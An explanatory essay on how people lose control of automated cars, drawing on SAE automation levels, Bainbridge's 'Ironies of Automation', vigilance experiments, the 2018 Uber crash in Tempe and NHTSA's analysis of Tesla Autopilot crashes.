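# How people lose control of automated systems: evidence from automated-car accidents

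## Who is in control of an automated car, and why supervising one is hard

In automated driving, sensors, computers and motors do some or all of the steering, accelerating, braking and watching the road. Many new cars can steer themselves and hold a speed on a highway, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Most of these vehicles still depend on a person, who may be a driver who watches the road while the car steers, a driver who may read until the car signals for help, or an employee in a distant office who answers a stopped car's requests for guidance. After a crash, investigators have to ask what that person could have done.

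To control a machine that acts by itself, a person has to notice or be warned that something is wrong, work out what is happening, and have working controls and enough time to change the outcome. Sitting near the pedals or being legally responsible is not enough.

People lose control in three ways. They may not be ready, because they are looking at a phone or have stopped following what the car is doing. They may learn of the problem too late, because the car gives no warning or gives it a second before impact. Or they may have no means to act, like a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi, or a remote worker who can respond to the car's requests for help but cannot press its brake. These categories overlap. Five seconds' warning might be plenty for someone watching the road but far too little for someone reading a book, so whether a warning comes too late depends partly on how ready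 the person was.

### Levels, limits and safe stops

The usual terms for who does what in an automated car come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, by the engineers' association SAE International. J3016 sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4, which matter most here, differ in who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning who must drive on or bring the car to safety when the system cannot continue.

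At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when needed. One example is Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, says in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the driver must detect both hazards and failures of the automation. This gives the driver one more thing to monitor than someone driving an ordinary car.

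At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving under set conditions, including watching the road. The person may look away but remains the fallback, and must resume driving when the car signals them to (a takeover request). Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, introduced in Germany in 2022 for slow motorway traffic, works this way. According to SAE's table of roles, reproduced in *Level of Driving Automation* by the law firm Simmons Wavelength, the person must also respond to certain failures in the vehicle and decide whether and how to bring it to a safe stop.

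At Level 4, the system monitors the road and is also its own fallback, so a passenger in a Waymo taxi has no driving duty.

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can run at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 on a side street. It also describes the role the designers expect a person to play, regardless of what that person does. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A Level 2 label is therefore good evidence of who was supposed to watch the road, but it doesn't show whether they did.

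Each of these systems also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its engineers designed it for. A traffic-jam system might work only on divided highways, below a certain speed, in dry weather. A car can leave this domain while still on its planned route if fog comes down or a road crew closes a lane.

When a Level 4 car cannot go on, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, to reach a safe state that SAE calls the minimal risk condition. A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing has clearly reached that state, but it is harder to say whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has. A Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) analysis of J3016 considers three cases. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the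 lane is the best available outcome. The same is true if a blizzard blocks a narrow road. In the third case, the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, even though the car can still roll and steer. The analysis counts this as a failure of the automated system, though a forgivable one.

If any state that a system reaches counts as minimal risk, then every system that can stop the car always reaches minimal risk and so qualifies as Level 4. Level 3 would cease to exist. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society analysis would therefore set the standard by what the vehicle and the road allow, regardless of the driving software's limits. It concedes that the software is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle, since it is unclear, for example, whether a brake actuator is part of the driving system.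 Still, a car that stops in a live lane endangers whoever comes up behind it, which seems a good reason not to lower the standard to fit the system's own shortcomings.

### Bainbridge's argument

Levels 2 and 3 both assume that a person who is not driving can start driving well when needed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, criticized the general form of this assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone sold such a car. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

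Bainbridge argued that a designer who regards human operators as unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little thought given to support. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge held that automation makes people worse at both.

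Taking over requires manual skill. When an experienced operator moves an industrial plant to a new output level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. A beginner overcorrects, and the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, and learning this takes time. Operators of manually run plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once must act without that knowledge, and must do so when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

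People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, even an attentive operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault until it no longer can, which hides the trend from the operator.

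How to handle a failure depends on the time available. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. Where failure takes only seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A car at 70 mph covers about 100 feet every second, so many highway emergencies leave only seconds to respond. Level 2 automation still leaves the response to the driver, with automatic emergency braking as a partial backstop.

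To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems, whose operators rarely step in, may therefore need the largest investment in training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony. People can generally buy and drive a Level 2 car without any training in using its automation.

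Bainbridge's paper is about process plants and contains few data of its own, so its argument may not carry over fully to cars. She feared that early supervisors were relying on manual experience that their successors would lack. For drivers, this is mostly a worry about the future, because most owners of automated cars still drive by hand often enough to keep their basic skills. Her concern that supervisors lack a current picture of the situation already applies to drivers, who can lose that picture within a single trip.

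### Experiments on watching and taking over

The half-hour figure comes from research into a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more blips as their watch went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He published his first results in 1948.

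*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by the Oxford psychologist Nir Shalev, describes the test. Observers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step each second. Twelve times in every twenty minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Some observers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

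According to the National Academies, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A break restored it fully. In one version of the test, Mackworth gave observers a second display with an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and told them to expect more signals then. Their performance did not improve. Another group received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and did sharply better. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) classify both the call and the break as salient interruptions, and add that feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline. A warning in an owner's manual seems much like the briefing that didn't help, while an alert during the drive seems more like the telephone call.

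The 10 percent drop is modest, although psychologists often call it steep. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Teichner also thought the literature was weak, because most experimenters gave people too little practice and few properly measured how well people detected the signal when fresh. In some more complicated tasks, with between 6 and 36 places where a signal might appear, the decline was slight or absent over several hours, although people still missed signals. Busy city driving may be more like those tasks than like watching a blank clock face. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, use a long, straight highway with little traffic as their example of a vigilance task and put rush-hour city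 traffic in a separate category.

For drivers, how rarely a signal appears probably matters more than how long they have to watch for it. The National Academies report that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and that people who first practised with frequent signals later do better than those who practised with rare ones. Mackworth's observers had 36 skips an hour to find, but the driver of a good Level 2 car may go for weeks without seeing it make a serious mistake, and so gets poor practice at catching one.

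Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background. They may see as well as before but need more evidence before they report anything, because they have learned that signals are rare. Or they may look away or daydream for part of the watch, which Klein and Feltmate point out is hard to distinguish in the data from a combination of the other two. The difference matters for cars because a camera aimed at the driver's face can detect when the driver looks away from the road, but is much less likely to detect that a driver who is looking straight ahead has stopped expecting anything to happen.

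After noticing a failure, the person must also decide what to do. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied that step in 1995. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that stands in for a human specialist's judgement, and varied how much control the person kept. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves. They took longer if they had low situation awareness, which is Endsley's term for perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing of information, because people who only receive a machine's answers do not build the understanding that comes from working them out. Human-factors researchers call the resulting state being out of the loop. It is close to Bainbridge's missing picture, but this study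 also measured a delay, which was in making decisions and not in steering or braking.

If passivity is the problem, one remedy would be to automate less and keep the person partly involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate degrees of automation for this reason, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that few studies had tested the idea systematically and that their results were mixed. Takeovers also depend on what is happening on the road. In *When Context Dominates*, a simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), the type of hazard affected takeovers more than whether the driver was chatting or doing a memory task. A pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash ahead did. Any fixed number of seconds for taking over will therefore suit some situations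 better than others.

### Complacency, automation bias and mode confusion

Accident reports often say that a driver "trusted the system too much". The phrase covers at least three different mistakes.

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it usually works. A driver whose car has kept its lane for months looks up less and less often. The NTSB uses the term "overreliance on automation" in much the same way, to mean depending too much on the system and failing to monitor it. Checking takes effort, and with a reliable system almost every check finds nothing, so complacency isn't just laziness.

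Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. It can affect even a driver who is watching the road. For example, a driver might see brake lights ahead, notice that the car is holding its speed, and conclude that the gap must be safe.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which functions the system is currently performing. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give a possible example from aviation. The crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992 may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Drivers can make a similar mistake. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, and a driver who mistakes one for the other is wrong about whether they must keep their hands on the wheel.

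A fix for one of these mistakes may not fix the others. Monitoring the driver's gaze may reduce complacency, but it will not help a driver who watches the road and still defers to the car. A driver who believes the automated steering is on when it has switched off needs a clearer display.

### The case for less human control

Supervising an automated car is hard, but that does not mean people should do more of the driving. More than 40,000 people die on US roads every year, and Azimi and colleagues attribute a large proportion of crashes to human error. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, inattention alone causes almost a third of fatal road accidents. The vigilance experiments apply to ordinary driving too, since someone steering by hand along an empty highway is also waiting for a rare event. On this view, an automated car should be compared with the driver who would otherwise be at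 the wheel, who is sometimes tired, drunk or texting. A car that occasionally fails with nobody able to step in could still kill fewer people than human drivers do. The people supervising automated cars in the crash reports also have some of these failings. In one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, the driver was impaired and the car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

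This argument is serious, and it may well be right for Level 4. But figures on the causes of crashes leave out the crashes that drivers prevent. Moments before each of the BlueCruise collisions, the driver of a car ahead swerved around the stationary vehicle that the BlueCruise car then hit, although one of those drivers lost control and hit the barriers. Automating the driving removes both driver errors and rescues like these, and the machine makes errors of its own. We can tell which effect is larger only by comparing crash rates, which is hard to do fairly.

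The argument is much weaker for Level 2. A Level 4 car takes over all the driving from a drunk or bored driver, but a Level 2 car still relies on that driver as the fallback while giving them less to do.

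## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a test car that could not classify a pedestrian

The person who supervises a driverless car during testing has much the same job as a Level 2 driver. In 2018 Uber was developing software meant to reach Level 4 on mapped routes. Until it did, an employee sat behind the wheel of each test car to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes it as the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. Rafaela Vasquez was the employee behind the wheel.

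### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was in the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mph limit. Its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. She had left the median on the car's left and was walking towards its lane.

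The software gave her a label and predicted where she would go, then changed both repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
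| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. An alert sounded at 0.2 seconds, and Vasquez turned the wheel at 0.02 seconds. The car had slowed a little before impact, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn. It struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

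### Why the software lost track of her

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. When the label changed, the software treated the object as new and no longer used its earlier positions. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.

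The software therefore discarded the evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways each time it relabelled her. When a label lasted long enough to produce a moving path, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had at most a few tenths of a second of history, in which a person on foot covers about a foot. The lane-following goal seems to have outweighed so small a movement, so the software predicted a vehicle or bicycle travelling alongside the car, out of its path.

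Even if the software had labelled the woman a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted her crossing from her observed speed, but only if it had kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian.

Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber trained operators for them on a closed course, with motorized dummies. But it had not designed the software to handle them, and left that to the person in the driver's seat. This is very close to Bainbridge's complaint that operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate.

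### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (jerk). When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason.

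The car gave the operator no signal when the one-second delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Vasquez therefore had 0.2 seconds to respond, which is too short for anyone to react.

Removing the one-second pause would have helped only somewhat. Because the system limited how quickly deceleration could increase, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. She might have had a better chance of surviving at that speed, but most of the lost time came earlier, in the four seconds when the software treated her as stationary or moving along the next lane.

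The Volvo also had a collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could warn a driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize commands from two systems.

For this hazard, the car was probably safer before Uber automated it. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. City Safety braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of these variations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research in Britain also recreated the crash on a closed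 course, using a dummy with a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

### The person behind the wheel

A camera facing Vasquez showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before impact and looking up about 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, she was looking there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. Records from the streaming provider show that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive.

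Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at, though in all of them she was looking away from the road. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for the last 19 minutes. NHPR reported that her lawyers later said she was looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The phone in the console was out of the camera's view, and because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the two accounts.

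The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view of her under the streetlights, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it hit her. The estimate may be slightly high, because an operator would also have needed some of that time to judge whether the car was about to respond by itself, and Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

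Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the driver to watch television.

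Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Her task was to watch for rare failures, which vigilance experiments suggest people do poorly. Uber relied mainly on rules to keep operators attentive. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Company policy banned hand-held phones, and the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* describes posters near the drivers' lounge that repeated the ban.

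Uber rarely checked whether operators followed these rules. Every car had a camera pointed at the driver, but managers usually looked at the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy called for dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

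### What happened to Uber and to Vasquez

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*). The criminal case went to Yavapai County because Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain its reasons. Polk recommended that police investigate Vasquez further and that an expert work out what a person in her seat should have been able to see.

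Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes it, the court can reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour. NHPR reported that the prosecutor told the hearing Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, and that her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The lawyer argued that a crash would eventually happen once Uber had left a single employee in the car.

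### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame. When the system fails, people may wrongly hold the operator responsible, even though the operator had only limited control over it.

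One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there shut off cooling pumps that the automatic system had started, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had left a recurring fault unrepaired for weeks. Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The public learned of those accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to take the blame more often when an accident becomes news at once, before anyone has established the causes.

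Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. The criminal outcome also fits Elish's idea well. Prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat, although other people at Uber had decided that the software would pause before braking, that City Safety would be off, and that one operator was enough.

It is harder to say that Vasquez had limited control than to say it of the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments. Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a working brake pedal and probably enough time to use it. Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the tablet or a phone.

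The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal fault, but naming the operator first affects how people read the list.

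Even so, most of the investigation is about the company. The NTSB addressed none of its six recommendations to operators, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. This suggests the agency probably wasn't protecting the technology at the operator's expense.

Visual Expert, a commentary site, objects that the NTSB's list of contributing factors omits the driving software, which misidentified Herzberg for more than four seconds and did not prompt Vasquez to take over in time. The NTSB does criticize the software elsewhere in its findings. The agency reasoned that unfinished software will inevitably fail, so the safety of a test depends on the safeguards around it. That seems right, but Uber had removed or weakened most of the safeguards other than the operator, so the test's safety depended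 heavily on one person's attention.

Automation complacency makes Vasquez's share of the blame harder to judge. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of it, which implies that Uber should have expected something similar from many of its operators. But she had placed a phone in the console before the car left the garage, which looks more like a decision than a gradual loss of attention. Dozens of earlier laps without a crash may explain that decision without excusing it. She probably deserved some of the blame, but the courts never decided how much belonged to Uber. A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, as one later did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, but Uber settled with the family.

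### Testing after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

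Uber also changed the car. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Engineers removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Within nine months, Uber and Volvo also solved the problems that had led them to switch off City Safety. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking commands should take priority, so City Safety could stay on.

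In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew what the test would contain, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle hazards they had not thought of. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

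Rules for testing changed less, at least at first. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force behind it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance called for either a second person in the front seat or extra training for a single operator. Companies did not have to apply for a permit, but all six testing in the state did.

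Arizona had made no such change by November 2019. An order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement of compliance only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it filed nothing. Another company could still have tested the same way. The state treated having a person in the car as a sufficient safeguard and did not ask how a company would keep that person attentive.

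NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California with an operator on board. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and check whether each company had a plan for keeping operators attentive. In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

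## Tesla Autopilot: what 956 crash reports showed about supervising drivers

Under the Standing General Order, NHTSA soon received hundreds of reports of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Most of the drivers were ordinary owners. No employer trained them or reviewed video of their driving, and only the car checked whether they were paying attention.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines two features described in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer uses lane markings and nearby vehicles to keep the car in its lane. Cruise control can run without Autosteer, which mattered in more than a hundred crashes.

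### How the car checked for attention

Autopilot's main check on drivers was a sensor in the steering wheel that measured turning force, or torque. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study from the nonprofit Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how it worked in 2020 Model 3s. The sensor could not register a motionless hand, so the driver had to move the wheel slightly or turn one of the small scroll wheels on it.

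If the car detected neither for a while, it showed a grey icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. This first reminder was silent and could last about 15 seconds. The car then showed a red icon and sounded a single tone, then two tones. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the drive.

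The check measured turning force, which shows that something is moving the wheel but not where the driver is looking. It could miss a hand on the wheel or accept another body part instead. About half of the reminders in the study came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, as did eight of the nine lockouts in which the researchers could see the driver's hands. Drivers ended 126 reminders with a knee or another body part, which is possible while holding a phone in both hands.

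The first reminder, a silent message on the central screen, was also badly suited to its purpose. A driver looking at a phone could easily miss it, and a driver watching the road had to look away to read it. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before the reminder, but only 56 percent while it was showing. A camera can check the driver's gaze directly, although Ford's BlueCruise later showed that cameras miss distraction too. The Model 3s in the study had a camera facing the driver, but Tesla was not yet using it to check gaze.

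### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas crashed into vehicles at emergency scenes. In June 2022 it expanded the work into an engineering analysis, EA22002, which covered about two million cars and closed in April 2024.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. They analysed 446 of these in detail, from January 2018 to August 2022, using video from the cars, crash recorders and data logs. The other 510 came from Standing General Order filings over the following year. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video or logs for only some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows:

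| Type of crash | Detailed analysis | Later filings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 |
| Too little evidence to judge | 66 | 65 | 131 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 31 | 50 | 81 |
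| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 |

NHTSA set aside the last five groups, 489 crashes in all. Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance package, was later investigated separately.

Of the remaining 467 crashes, 13 were fatal, and 14 people died in them. All 13 were frontal collisions. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. Four months earlier, another Model Y had seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it, and could have avoided the child or at least hit them less hard.

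Emergency scenes remained a problem for Autopilot. In February 2023 a Model S using it hit a fire truck parked across a lane of a California interstate at about 70 mph. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injured his brother. It happened at around four in the morning, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

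### Time to act, and no action

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed analysis, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes and for between five and ten seconds in another 40. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

NHTSA also established what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82 percent, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78 percent, the driver steered that late or not at all. So most of these drivers had working controls and several seconds to use them, but they weren't ready.

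These reports show that in most of the frontal crashes with usable timing, an attentive driver would have had a real chance to prevent the collision or make it less severe. They do not show how often drivers fail to catch Autopilot's mistakes, because a driver who brakes in time usually has no crash to report. Tesla also does not learn of every crash, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a reliable crash rate. NHTSA gives no matching figures for cars driven by hand, where drivers also brake late.

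NHTSA found that the drivers had also been meeting Tesla's requirements for attention. The timing of the reminders helps explain how a driver could meet those requirements without supervising the car. Someone could nudge the wheel, look down and miss a hazard that was in plain view for ten seconds, all before the car made a sound.

In the 145 crashes on slippery roads, the car generally left its lane almost immediately after losing grip, so better supervision at that moment would often have been too late. The driver's main chance to avoid a crash came earlier, when deciding whether to use Autopilot on a wet road. Tesla advised against using it in such conditions, but the car allowed it.

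### Cancelling the steering by accident

In the 111 inadvertent overrides, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer without realizing it. Turning the wheel with more than a certain force disengaged Autosteer but left cruise control on. The car kept its speed and began to drift. Of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 ended in a crash less than five seconds after the override.

This is mode confusion. The attention check may have made it more likely, because drivers had to turn the wheel slightly to pass it, but turning the wheel harder cancelled the automatic steering. It is unclear how many overrides began as responses to the check. NHTSA blamed a combination of disengaged drivers and Autopilot's design. An attentive driver would often feel the car drifting, but would have only a few seconds to realize that they had to steer again.

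When a driver steered while Autopilot was on, it resisted and then switched its steering off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, which is a particular concern if, as Endsley and Kiris suggested, passivity makes people lose track of a situation.

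### Rival systems and the name "Autopilot"

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and took much of the control. It also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Rivals used words like "assist" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the car work together.

Evidence that the name "Autopilot" misleads drivers is mixed. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports on an IIHS survey of 600 regular users of partially automated cars. In it, 42 percent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 53 percent of people using General Motors' Super Cruise and 12 percent of those using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47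 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Being comfortable treating a car as self-driving is different from believing that it is, so these surveys don't necessarily conflict. They suggest that changing the name would not solve most of the problem.

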